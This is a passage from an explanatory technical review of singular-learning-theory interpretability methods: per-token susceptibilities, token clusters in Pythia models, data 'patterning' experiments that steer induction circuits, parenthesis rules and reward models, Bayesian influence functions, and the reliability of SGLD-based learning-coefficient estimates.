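| Always a newline | Newline | 1/2 | +1/2 | 1 |
| Either | Capital | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either | Newline | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The shared mode, with strength 0.71, captures the pattern that a full stop leads to a capital or a newline. The contrast mode, with strength 0.58, separates the contexts that lead to a capital from those that lead to a newline. The third context has no weight in the contrast mode, and would still have none if it led to a capital 70% of the time, because the shared mode would then absorb the preference.

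Chen and Murfet computed approximate modes for text from the Pile. For contexts of two tokens, one mode connects "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with the next token "to". Another connects "(ii" and "(v" with a closing bracket. Many other modes involve commas, full stops or newlines. They did not scale the columns by frequency, so the results illustrate the definition but do not follow it exactly.

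### A susceptibility as a weighted sum

The modes supply a new way to write a per-token susceptibility. For a token y in context x, let s_αβ(xy) be the weight of x in the context pattern of mode α times the weight of y in the token pattern of mode β. Gordon and colleagues call these numbers propensities, and they depend only on the data. The loss on any token is a weighted sum

ℓ_xy(w) = Σ s_αβ(xy) · Φ_αβ(w)

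where Φ_αβ(w) combines the network's losses on all tokens according to how strongly each one follows the pair of patterns α and β. A covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the susceptibility splits up in the same way:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

Here χ_αβ is a head's response to the pair of patterns, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average over the training distribution zero. The propensities come from the data and the responses come from the network.

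If "to" after "in order" and "to" after "in response" have nearly the same propensities, they also have nearly the same susceptibility in every head, so their rows in the response matrix lie close together. Tokens that follow one strong mode should form a cluster, provided the network responds to that mode. If two tokens differ only in a mode that the network has not learned, their rows can coincide. Gordon and colleagues compare a cluster to a spectral line, a frequency at which a material absorbs light strongly because it matches one of the material's natural vibrations.

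The full-stop example shows that one mode per cluster is too simple an explanation. A capital after the always-capital context and a newline after the always-newline context have the same propensity for the shared mode paired with itself (0.71) and for the contrast mode paired with itself (0.87). They differ only in the sign of some mixed propensities, which combine the context pattern of one mode with the token pattern of another. A network that responded only to modes paired with themselves would therefore put both tokens at the same point. Gordon and colleagues found capitals and newlines after full stops in separate clusters, so the explanation also requires the network to respond to mixed pairs.

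The weighted sum is an identity that would hold for any complete set of perpendicular patterns, even randomly chosen ones, so it does not by itself show that singular value decomposition picks out the patterns to which networks respond. The propensities do not depend on the modes' strengths, so weak modes can have large weights. The squares of a token's propensities add up to one divided by the probability of its context. For a context that makes up a millionth of the data, they add up to a million, and most long contexts are much rarer. Tokens will cluster by their strong modes only if the network barely responds to the weak ones.

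Chen and Murfet give a reason to expect this. A network has limited capacity and tends to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones, so the gradients of its loss may hardly depend on the weak modes. They define an effective data distribution as the closest distribution to the real one that uses only the strongest modes. They prove that if the gradients are nearly the same under both distributions, SGLD chains that share the same noise stay close together. An LLC estimate would then describe the loss landscape of the effective distribution rather than that of the real one.

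The theorem requires the localization strength γ to exceed nβ times the largest curvature of the loss. By the formula for quadratic losses, every direction then contributes less than half of its exact value to the estimate, so the guarantee covers only heavily localized sampling. The premise about the gradients depends on plausibility arguments.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues looked for the predicted clusters in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million weights. They sampled 780,000 tokens with their contexts, 60,000 from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, and estimated a susceptibility for each of 32 components of the network.

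Their method of finding clusters relies on a quantity called conductance. Connect each point to its nearest neighbors, and give an edge more weight the closer its two points are. For a set S that contains less than half of the total weight,

conductance(S) = (weight of the edges that leave S) / (total edge weight at the points of S)

If the edge weights at the points of a set add up to 100, and edges to outside points account for 20 of that, the set's conductance is 0.2. A low conductance means that the points are mostly neighbors of each other.

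1. Standardize each component's column, then subtract each token's mean over the components.
2. Connect each point to its 45 nearest neighbors. The edge weights adjust to the local density, so that sparse regions are not cut off.
3. Pick a random starting point among those not yet visited. Simulate a random walk along the edges that jumps back to the start with probability 0.001 at each step, and rank points by how much time the walk spends there. In practice, the ranking covers about 10,000 points.
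4. Consider the top of this ranking, cut off at every possible place, and keep the cutoff with the lowest conductance.
5. If the result contains more than 99% of the ranked points, the start was inside a large mass without a nearby boundary, so discard all of them. If it contains fewer than 20, discard the starting point as isolated. Otherwise, record a cluster.
6. Remove the points from the list of possible starting points, and repeat until fewer than 0.1% remain.

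Most early attempts land in the dense middle and fail. Once those points are removed, the procedure finds separate groups around the edge. It sets no fixed upper limit on conductance, so some of the recorded clusters may have rather loose boundaries.

The clustering produced 510 clusters, with an average of 976 points each. Together they contain at most about 498,000 of the 780,000 points, so more than a third of the points are in no cluster. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labeled each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also examined 30 clusters chosen at random. In most of these, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

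If susceptibilities reflect why a token follows its context, the same token should appear in different clusters when it has different jobs.

| Token | Role in some clusters | Role in other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication | Emphasis in formatted text |
| Opening parenthesis | Start of a function's arguments, as in f(x) | Start of a label, as in (a) |
| Slash | Division | Separator in a date or a web address |
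| Dollar sign | Start of a formula | End of a formula |
| 00 | Minutes in a time of day | Part of a hexadecimal number |
| Quotation mark | Start of a quotation | End of a quotation |

Different tokens with the same function should also appear in the same cluster. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Another contains the letters h, u, y, o and w only where they are variables after a multiplication sign. A large cluster of 7,071 points consists of prepositions, often after a passive verb.

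Some clusters correspond to successive parts of a larger structure. In web pages, separate clusters contain the opening angle bracket of a tag, the name of the tag, the name of an attribute, the equals sign with its quotation mark, and the closing bracket. Others contain the start of the closing tag and the name inside it, which has to repeat the name in the opening tag. Mathematics problems have a similar sequence of clusters, from "Let" or "Suppose" through the definition of a variable to "Calculate" or "What is", and then to answers such as "True" and "False".

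Many of these examples are formulaic, partly because Gordon and colleagues took the same number of tokens from each subset, so automatically generated mathematics problems make up one thirteenth of the sample. The number 510 depends on this mixture of text and these settings as much as on the network. Still, the separation by role is a substantial advance over the results for the small transformer, where the researchers could name only a handful of patterns.

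The clusters reflect the shape of the posterior as well as the random perturbation of the weights. As a baseline, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, so that the random draws followed a plain Gaussian around the trained weights and ignored the loss landscape. The components' responses became more alike, and the first principal component explained 87% of the variance instead of 71%. The procedure still found 288 clusters, with an average of 567 points, but it no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. A good deal of clustering therefore survives without the loss landscape. The researchers acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality for comparing the two sets.

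### The same clusters in larger models

To see whether the patterns persist, Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same text in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. They kept the same points in each of the 510 clusters and measured the conductance again, using neighbors defined by each larger model. In every model, the clusters had conductance well below 1, while sets of randomly chosen points had values close to 1.

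Tokens that cluster in the small model thus tend to stay near each other in the larger ones. But the comparison with random points is a weak test, because many clusters consist of occurrences of a single token, such as a closing bracket, while a random set contains many different tokens. Any network that responds similarly to most closing brackets would give such a cluster a lower conductance than a random set. Comparing each cluster with other occurrences of the same tokens would show whether the finer division by role also persists.

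They also ran the whole procedure again on each larger model.

| Weights in the model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

The larger models have fewer clusters, almost all with a recognizable theme, and most of these themes had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A model with a hundred times as many weights has presumably learned more patterns, so the number of clusters can't be a count of the patterns a model has learned. Gordon and colleagues suggest that larger models have fewer clusters because SGLD samples large weight spaces less well, distances become noisier when there are more components, and a larger model responds to more modes at once, which blurs the boundaries between clusters. They think larger models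 may require a method that describes each token as a combination of several patterns instead of assigning it to one cluster.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders already describe tokens as combinations of patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on a language model's internal vectors. It converts each vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers interpret a feature by reading the text where its value is high. Some features have high values on closing brackets, for example, or on the names of months.

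Gordon and colleagues checked whether their clusters correspond to such features. They had no sparse autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for Pythia-70M, a different model from the same family. Each one converts a vector of 512 numbers into a list of 32,768 features. They used the autoencoders for three middle layers, which gave about 98,000 features to choose from.

For each cluster, they took up to 30 contexts and ran Pythia-70M on a window of about 60 tokens around the token in question. They counted a feature as unusually active if its value at that token was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile of its values in the window. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active in at least 80% of the contexts.

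By this criterion, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. One cluster consists mostly of opening parentheses after function names in algebra problems, and its matching feature was unusually active in 93.3% of the contexts. To check that the features were specific, the researchers measured how often each was unusually active on samples from 20 other clusters. The rate was 4.3% for the parenthesis feature and below 5% for almost all the matching features.

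This baseline shows that the matching features are selective, but not how often an arbitrary group of similar tokens would match one of the 98,000 features. The criterion also uses the feature's value at the token's own position, where the network has already received the token as input, whereas a susceptibility concerns the prediction of the token from what came before. A feature that detects closing brackets could therefore match a cluster of closing brackets even if it plays no part in predicting them. To judge whether 50.8% is high, one would need the match rate for groups that share the same tokens but mix their roles, which Gordon and colleagues do not report.

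The clusters without a match are just as hard to interpret. Several features are usually active on one token, while the clustering procedure looks for a single group, so the two methods may describe different aspects of the same token. The unmatched half could also reflect differences between Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. They present it as a sign that the methods are consistent, and don't claim that clusters and features correspond one to one.

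## Testing the link by changing the training data

A susceptibility predicts what will happen if the training data change, so the most direct way to check it is to change the data and retrain the network. Retraining can show that the tokens that stand out in the response matrix are the ones that make a circuit form, which researchers can't establish by matching susceptibilities to what they already knew about a finished network.

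Retraining also goes well beyond what the theory covers. The shift in the data is large, the network starts from random weights, and gradient descent replaces the localized posterior. If the network still changes as predicted, the method works under harder conditions than its derivation assumes. A failed prediction is more ambiguous, because it could come from a poor estimate, too large a shift, or a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

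### Inverting the response matrix

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the structural change they want and calculate the change in the data that should produce it. Let the vector μ hold the posterior averages of several observables, such as the component losses of the heads, and let the vector h hold the extra weight on several kinds of data. For small shifts, and leaving out the factor nβ,

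dμ = χ dh

Here χ is the response matrix, with a row for each observable and a column for each kind of data. Patterning solves this equation for the data, with the wanted change as dμ:

dh = χ† dμ

The matrix χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ, which exists even if χ is not square. It gives the smallest change in the data (by sum of squares) that produces the target. If no change produces the target exactly, it gives the smallest of the changes that come closest.

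A singular value decomposition shows how this works. It splits the response matrix into pairs, each with a data pattern v, a structural pattern u and a singular value σ. Shifting the data along v moves the observables along u, σ times as far. The pseudo-inverse runs each pair backward and divides by σ:

χ = Σ σ_α u_α v_αᵀ  and  χ† = Σ (1/σ_α) v_α u_αᵀ

Suppose there are two heads and two kinds of text, A and B. The first head responds to A with strength 1 and to B with strength 0.9, and the second head does the reverse. The rows of χ are then (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its singular values are 1.9, for moving the two heads' values in the same direction, and 0.1, for moving them in opposite directions. To raise both values by 0.019, we need 0.01 more weight on each kind of text. To raise the first by 0.019 and lower the second by 0.019, we need 0.19 more weight on A and 0.19 less on B, which is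 19 times as large a change in each weight.

Dividing by a small singular value also magnifies errors. Suppose sampling noise changes our estimate of the two 0.9 entries. We still want to move the heads apart by 0.019 each.

| Estimate of the 0.9 entries | Change in A's weight, plain pseudo-inverse | Change in A's weight, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | +0.19 | +0.095 |
| 0.95 | +0.38 | +0.076 |
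| 1.01 | −1.90 | −0.019 |

An error of 0.05 doubles the prescribed change, and an error of 0.11 makes it ten times too large and reverses its direction. The same errors hardly affect the prescription for moving both heads together.

The last column uses ridge regularization, which replaces the factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + κ) for a small constant κ, here 0.01. In matrix form, the ridge inverse is χᵀ(χχᵀ + κI)⁻¹. This limits every pair's factor to at most 1/(2√κ), which is 5 in this example. However, even with a perfect estimate, the heads move only half as far apart as we wanted.

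This problem can arise in practice because the heads of the small transformer respond so similarly. When Wang and Murfet analyzed all 16 heads together, the first principal component explained 95.75% of the variance, the second 2.24% and the fifth 0.24%. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the second singular value is about 6.5 times smaller than the first, and the fifth about 20 times smaller. Elliott and Murfet warn that even a good estimate of χ can give a poor estimate of its pseudo-inverse. The ridge version with a fixed κ avoids this problem, but the experiments below did not use it.

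### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

For their first experiment, Wang and Murfet chose a target that makes the inversion trivial. If the target is one of the structural patterns u, the formula gives the paired data pattern v, and σ affects only the size of the change. They picked the second principal component, which contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads. Tokens in repeated sequences have strongly negative scores on this component.

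The researchers computed a susceptibility for every head and every token in enough text for about 4,000 training steps, then used each token's score on this component to weight its loss. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1. Tokens with scores below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting, and the weight varied linearly for scores in between. With a weight of 0, a token stays in the text but the network's errors on it don't count toward the loss. At each setting, they trained four networks from different random starting points, repeating the same text up to about step 20,000, well after the circuit normally forms.

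The main measure was the prefix-matching score, which is high when a head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The score depends only on attention, so it is independent of the susceptibilities used to set the weights.

| Weight on repeated sequences | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component (one network each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
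| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, with higher scores; often three | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. With a weight of 0, their susceptibilities to repeated sequences shrank to about a tenth of their usual size. With weights of 2 and 4, the susceptibilities rose much sooner but ended only slightly higher. The value in the last column of the table is lower at a weight of 4 than at 1, so it does not track the strength of the circuit.

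As a side effect of the intervention, the networks with a weight of 0 also responded differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. On ordinary text, the networks with a weight of 1 had the lowest loss and those with a weight of 0 had the highest, so a stronger induction circuit did not make the model better overall.

The networks with a weight of 1 control well for the repeated text and the shorter training. But Wang and Murfet report no comparison with a simple rule that finds repeated pairs of tokens and changes their weights. If errors on repeated sequences no longer count, a network gets little training signal for copying them, so one would expect fewer induction heads even without any theory of susceptibilities. The experiment shows that the second component picks out tokens that drive the circuit's formation, but not that susceptibilities pick them out better than a method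 that uses less compute. Computing the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the network.

Wang and Murfet also changed the training data to test the spacing fin, the thin sheet of space tokens in plots of the response matrix. When they shortened every run of spaces to a single space and retrained, the fin's tokens spread out along the body. In another network's training text, they gave each closing curly bracket a 50% chance of becoming a run of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. But they plotted this network on the altered text and the original network on ordinary text, so part of the new fin could come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Plotting the original network on the altered text would show whether it does.

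### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The second experiment is more demanding because the altered data have to change which of two rules a network learns, when both rules fit every training example. The task, from Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training set leaves out all strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but nest incorrectly, such as "))((". A network can therefore classify the training set perfectly by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by comparing the two counts (the Equal-Count rule). Its accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 if it learned Nested and near 0 if it learned Equal-Count.

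Both rules achieve the same loss, so by the free energy formula a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet used two observables, the rise in loss around a Nested solution and around an Equal-Count solution. To favor Nested, the target is to lower the first and raise the second by the same amount. If the rows χᴺ and χᴱ of the response matrix are perpendicular and equally long, the pseudo-inverse gives

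dh ∝ χᴱ − χᴺ

They started from this difference without establishing that the two conditions hold. They averaged χᴺ over three networks with accuracies of about 0.91 on the omitted strings, and χᴱ over three networks with accuracies of 0.111, 0.001 and 0.000. They then searched 1,024 training strings for the largest differences and described what they saw.

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They had high susceptibilities for Nested, so adding them should favor Equal-Count.
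- "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones. They had high susceptibilities for Equal-Count, so adding them should favor Nested.

The researchers wrote programs to generate more strings of each type, so the final datasets follow a human description rather than the computed weights. The description of the "almost equal" strings was also selective. The most extreme examples were correctly nested strings with no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used incorrectly nested ones that were nearly as extreme.

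They trained 100 networks on each dataset, combining 10 random starting points with 10 orders of the data.

| Training data | Change to the original 200,000 strings | Predicted to favor | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | — | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | 36,600 incorrect strings replaced | Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | 67,100 incorrect strings removed, four copies each of about 19,000 added | Nested | 0.497 |

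All 100 networks trained on the extra "almost nested" strings learned Equal-Count. This is impressive partly because one might have expected near misses to push a network to check the nesting more carefully.

The shift toward Nested is smaller. The mean of 0.497 is an average accuracy, which only roughly matches the share of networks that learned the rule because some networks fall between the two extremes. If the 100 networks were independent, the standard error of the difference from the original mean would be at most about 0.07, so a difference of 0.19 would be unlikely to be chance. However, networks that share starting points and data orders are not fully independent. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to rarity. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are "almost equal" but only about 500 are "almost nested", so extra copies of "almost nested" strings change the data more.

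They also checked the proposed mechanism by estimating learning coefficients for 15 existing networks on each dataset. With "almost nested" strings, the coefficient rose substantially for Nested networks and hardly changed for Equal-Count networks, as predicted. With "almost equal" strings, the coefficient fell for all the networks, although it was predicted to rise for Equal-Count ones. It fell most for Nested networks, so the gap between the rules still moved in favor of Nested.

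Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction. Another possible cause is that they treated the susceptibility of the loss as the response of the learning coefficient, although the two can have opposite signs. A control with other kinds of near misses would also help, because the only comparison is with the original dataset.

Neither experiment tested the predicted size of an effect. Wang and Murfet did not calculate how much earlier an induction head should form at a weight of 2, or what share of networks should learn Nested. To test this, one could shift the data by 1%, 2% and 4%, retrain, and compare the change in each observable with the linear prediction, χ dh. If the two agree for the smallest shifts and the error grows for larger ones, the results would show where the prediction stops working.

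### Predicting the loss on a single example

The observables so far describe a network's structure, and their connection to what the network does is indirect. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the loss on a chosen query, such as one image or one passage of text, as the observable. This comes closest to measuring a behavior. The Bayesian influence of training example i on query j is minus a covariance over the localized posterior:

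BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

A negative value means that more weight on the example should lower the loss on the query.

The earlier one-weight model has losses (w − 1)² on type A and (w + 1)² on type B. With nβ = 10 and no localization term, the draws of w have variance 0.05. The influence of A on itself is −0.205 and its influence on B is +0.195, so weighting A more heavily in the training data should improve the predictions on A and worsen those on B.

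Classical influence functions make the same kind of prediction by multiplying the slope of the query's loss, the inverse of the Hessian (the curvature of the training loss) and the slope of the example's loss. In the one-weight model, this product contributes −0.2 and +0.2, and the remaining −0.005 in both values comes from the curvature of the two losses. Elliott and Murfet prove that in a regular model, the covariance and the classical formula agree to leading order. In a singular model the Hessian has no inverse, so practitioners add a constant to every curvature, which is called damping. Kreer and colleagues show that the localization strength γ plays the same role in the leading term of the Bayesian version.

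For large networks, even the damped Hessian is too big to invert, so other methods approximate it or leave it out. EK-FAC, the strongest competing method in these tests, approximates the Hessian for each layer using smaller matrices. TRAK compresses the slopes by random projection, then corrects for curvature. GradSim ignores curvature and takes the dot product of the two slopes.

Kreer and colleagues compared the methods by training 100 networks on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they predicted the query losses by adding up the influences of its examples, then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. A correlation of 1 means that a method gets the order exactly right. Ranks ignore scale, so this again doesn't test the predicted sizes. But it covers many random changes to the data, so it is a much broader test than the two patterning experiments.

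The experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, used a classifier with about two million weights and 10,000 test images as queries, and the whole procedure was repeated five times. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better when the datasets were small and slightly worse when they were large, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. Both methods beat TRAK and GradSim, although TRAK usually averages over several trained networks and had only one here.

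The scores varied a lot between the five repetitions, but the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and GradSim largely agreed within each repetition. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss much of the effects of individual examples.

The results for language were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and predicted the losses on 256 other sequences.

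| Method | Mean rank correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian score is half that of EK-FAC and well below that of GradSim, which uses only the slopes of the landscape. It is the best score from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better settings to close it. The gap may also exist because they let only the attention weights vary when sampling from language models, while fine-tuning changed all the weights.

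This result matters for the rest of the evidence because nearly all the findings about heads and clusters come from language models and use the same kind of sampling. Averages over thousands of tokens could still be accurate when individual examples are ranked poorly, but the poor ranking gives little reason to trust the susceptibility of any one token.

Kreer and colleagues compared the computing requirements of their method and EK-FAC on larger language models, but did not retrain the models. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they tried. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked tokens with related meanings, such as "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

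### Reweighting the training data of a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues combine the two ideas by inverting a response matrix whose observables are losses on a benchmark. They work with a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and they tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers. The benchmark, RM-Bench, has three splits. In the Easy split, the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one. In the Normal split, the styles match, and in the Hard split, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

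The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affects a nine-billion-parameter model's loss on each split. They wanted to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, and used the pseudo-inverse to convert this target into a weight for each pair. About 5% of these weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the model from five random seeds.

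| Split | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Accuracy on Easy and Hard moved in the intended directions by about 14 points each. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, although the aim was to lower the loss there. The researchers chose the target and strength after trying several on this benchmark, so part of the gain reflects tuning. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that they also used to make that choice.

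As a control, they reweighted the pairs by length alone, with weights of a similar scale. This overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and it lowered performance on RewardBench 2 much more than the susceptibility-based weights did. So the susceptibilities contributed something that a simple length rule did not. The induction experiment lacked this kind of comparison.

At the strength Wang and colleagues used, the first-order formula predicts changes about as large as the losses themselves, so the predicted size of the effect does not apply. They take only the direction from the theory and treat its usefulness at this strength as an empirical finding.

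They also traced a failure back to the data. Accuracy on Easy had dropped by 44.1 points for harmless questions that sound dangerous. A possible cause was that the method had sharply reduced the weights of 2,112 pairs in which a full answer was preferable to a short refusal. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained.

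The same weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in a smaller model of the same Gemma 2 family and by 13.6 points in a larger one, without new susceptibility measurements. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

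## How reliable the estimates and the small-model results are

Retraining can confirm that an estimated susceptibility has the right sign even if its size is badly wrong. To check the size of an estimate, researchers need a network whose exact learning coefficient they can calculate. The only general way to calculate it is an algebraic method called resolution of singularities, which is intractable for nearly every network of interest. Nobody has exact values for a transformer language model, so Wang and colleagues defend only the ordering of their estimates.

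### Tests against exact values

Deep linear networks are the main exception. They multiply the input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could always compute the same result, but the set of optimal weights has a complicated shape, and mathematicians have worked out learning coefficients for it.

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on these networks by generating optimal weights at random and comparing each estimate with the lowest coefficient among all optimal weights of that network. The match was close, but Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that this lowest coefficient is only a lower bound on the correct value, which is the coefficient at the sampled weights.

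The two can differ, for example, in a network with one input weight a and two output weights b₁ and b₂, where the correct output is always zero. The loss is a²(b₁² + b₂²). At a = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1, only changes to a raise the loss, so the coefficient is 1/2. At a = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, changing either output weight raises the loss, so the coefficient is 1. Both solutions are optimal, but the lower bound is correct only for the first.

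Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter benchmark by constructing two sets of optimal weights whose exact coefficients they could calculate. The first set, called special weights, has the lowest possible coefficient and covers networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. The second set, called generic weights, is less degenerate. Calculating its exact coefficients requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 weights. The researchers then compared five samplers.

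Every sampler gave estimates that were right on average at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. Two adaptive samplers, which adjust each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked more pairs of networks correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of them, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice when the step size is too large.

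Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the coefficient at the special weights but was accurate at the generic ones, where the adaptive samplers overestimated it. Either error can exaggerate the difference between a more degenerate solution and a less degenerate one.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the learning coefficients of individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile. They had no exact values to compare against, so they checked whether the estimates were stable. The adaptive sampler gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. With too large a step, plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number with no sign of the error.

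This is a concern for the small-transformer results because Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD, with settings based on those of Wang and colleagues. They call sampling quality the main limitation of their method and write that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. Still, the curves that Wang and colleagues estimated cannot be mainly noise, because they sorted the heads mostly by their known types.

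### A soft count of steep directions

Even a perfect sampler would not return the exact coefficient at the settings in use. Baker and colleagues set nβ = 30 and γ = 300. By the formula for a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature κ then adds

½ · 30κ / (30κ + 300)

to the estimate, while its exact contribution is 1/2 for any κ above zero. SGLD introduces a further error because it moves in finite steps. Working through the update rule for a quadratic loss shows that the variance of the draws is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηs/4), where s = nβκ + γ and η is the step size, here 0.001.

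| Curvature κ | Exact contribution | Estimate from perfect draws | Estimate from SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.60 |
| 130 | 0.50 | 0.46 | None: the draws diverge |

The third column shows that the estimate is a soft count of steep directions. A direction counts fully if its curvature is far above 10, about half if it is near 10, and hardly at all if it is far below. The estimates can therefore rank two components in the opposite order from their exact coefficients. Suppose one head has ten directions of curvature 1 and another has two directions of curvature 100. The exact coefficients are 5 and 1, but perfect draws would give estimates of 0.45 and 0.91.

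The last column shows that a few very steep directions could dominate an SGLD estimate. Whether they do depends on the network's steepest directions, which a researcher would have to measure. Repeating the sampling does not correct the error, because every chain would converge to the same 2.60. Hitchcock and colleagues run several chains with separate data and noise and report the standard error across them, which measures random error well but could be tiny even when the estimate is wrong. A step size of 0.0001 would bring the value down to 0.50, close to the 0.45 from perfect draws. The chains would then take about 67 steps instead of 7 to move away from their starting point in the flat directions, so they would need to be longer than the usual 200 steps.

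The count also depends on how the network scales its weights. For example, a model might multiply its input by a and then by b, with the loss 2.5(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 computes the same function, and the exact coefficient is 1/2 at every such pair. But the curvature across the line of solutions is 5(a² + b²), which depends on how the model divides the product between the two weights.

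| a | b | Curvature | Estimate from perfect draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 21.25 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1/10 | about 500 | 0.49 |

An estimate can therefore rise or fall during training because the weights grow or shrink, even if what the network computes stays the same. Ji and colleagues also had to choose a scale for their study of Pythia-1B. They measured each change to a weight relative to the typical size of the weights in the same group at the end of training, and they list this fixed choice as a limitation.

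Raising nβ may not solve these problems, because the estimate may never stop changing. Ji and colleagues calculated the quadratic part of the estimate over a wide range of temperatures for all 144 components of Pythia-1B, and it never leveled off. When they raised the ratio of nβ to γ a hundredfold, the estimate grew by a factor of about 16. The curvatures form a continuous range, with no gap between directions that the data constrain and directions that they leave free. There is therefore no natural cutoff for counting the constrained directions, and an estimate means little without the settings that produced it.

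### How far the draws move

The localized posterior is supposed to stay near the trained weights. With γ = 300, a weight that doesn't affect the loss varies with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. This is small compared with a weight of 1 but nearly three times the size of a weight of 0.02.

In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD chains with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the localization strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the draws, which followed the Gaussian around the trained weights. They therefore drew from that Gaussian directly and kept only draws that met fixed limits, such as a change in the model's accuracy of at most two percentage points.

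Within those limits, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. When the draws changed the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average rise in loss typically differed from the quadratic prediction by at most 0.04%. A calculation from curvatures alone would therefore have given nearly the same estimates. This weakens the case that singular learning theory explains what the estimates measure. The theory's distinctive claim concerns directions in which the loss is flatter than quadratic, growing as w⁴ for example, and these directions made almost no difference to estimates in this region.

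Draws from farther away reflect more than curvature. Ji and colleagues found that changes in the ordinary SGLD estimates tracked how far the loss departed from a quadratic, with a typical correlation of 0.50 after adjusting for other factors. This departure followed a trend common to all components and did not distinguish the ones that match brackets. However, the SGLD estimates also tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket (0.46), which none of the local measures did. The distant draws may therefore contain useful information, but it is harder to say what they measure.

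*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) proposes using finite-scale responses as practical diagnostics alongside the exact coefficients. In its experiments, the responses behaved in qualitatively similar ways across mixture models, reduced-rank regression and neural networks. On this view, a researcher would report how the response varies with temperature instead of choosing one temperature and calling the result a learning coefficient.

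### What the convergence theorems cover

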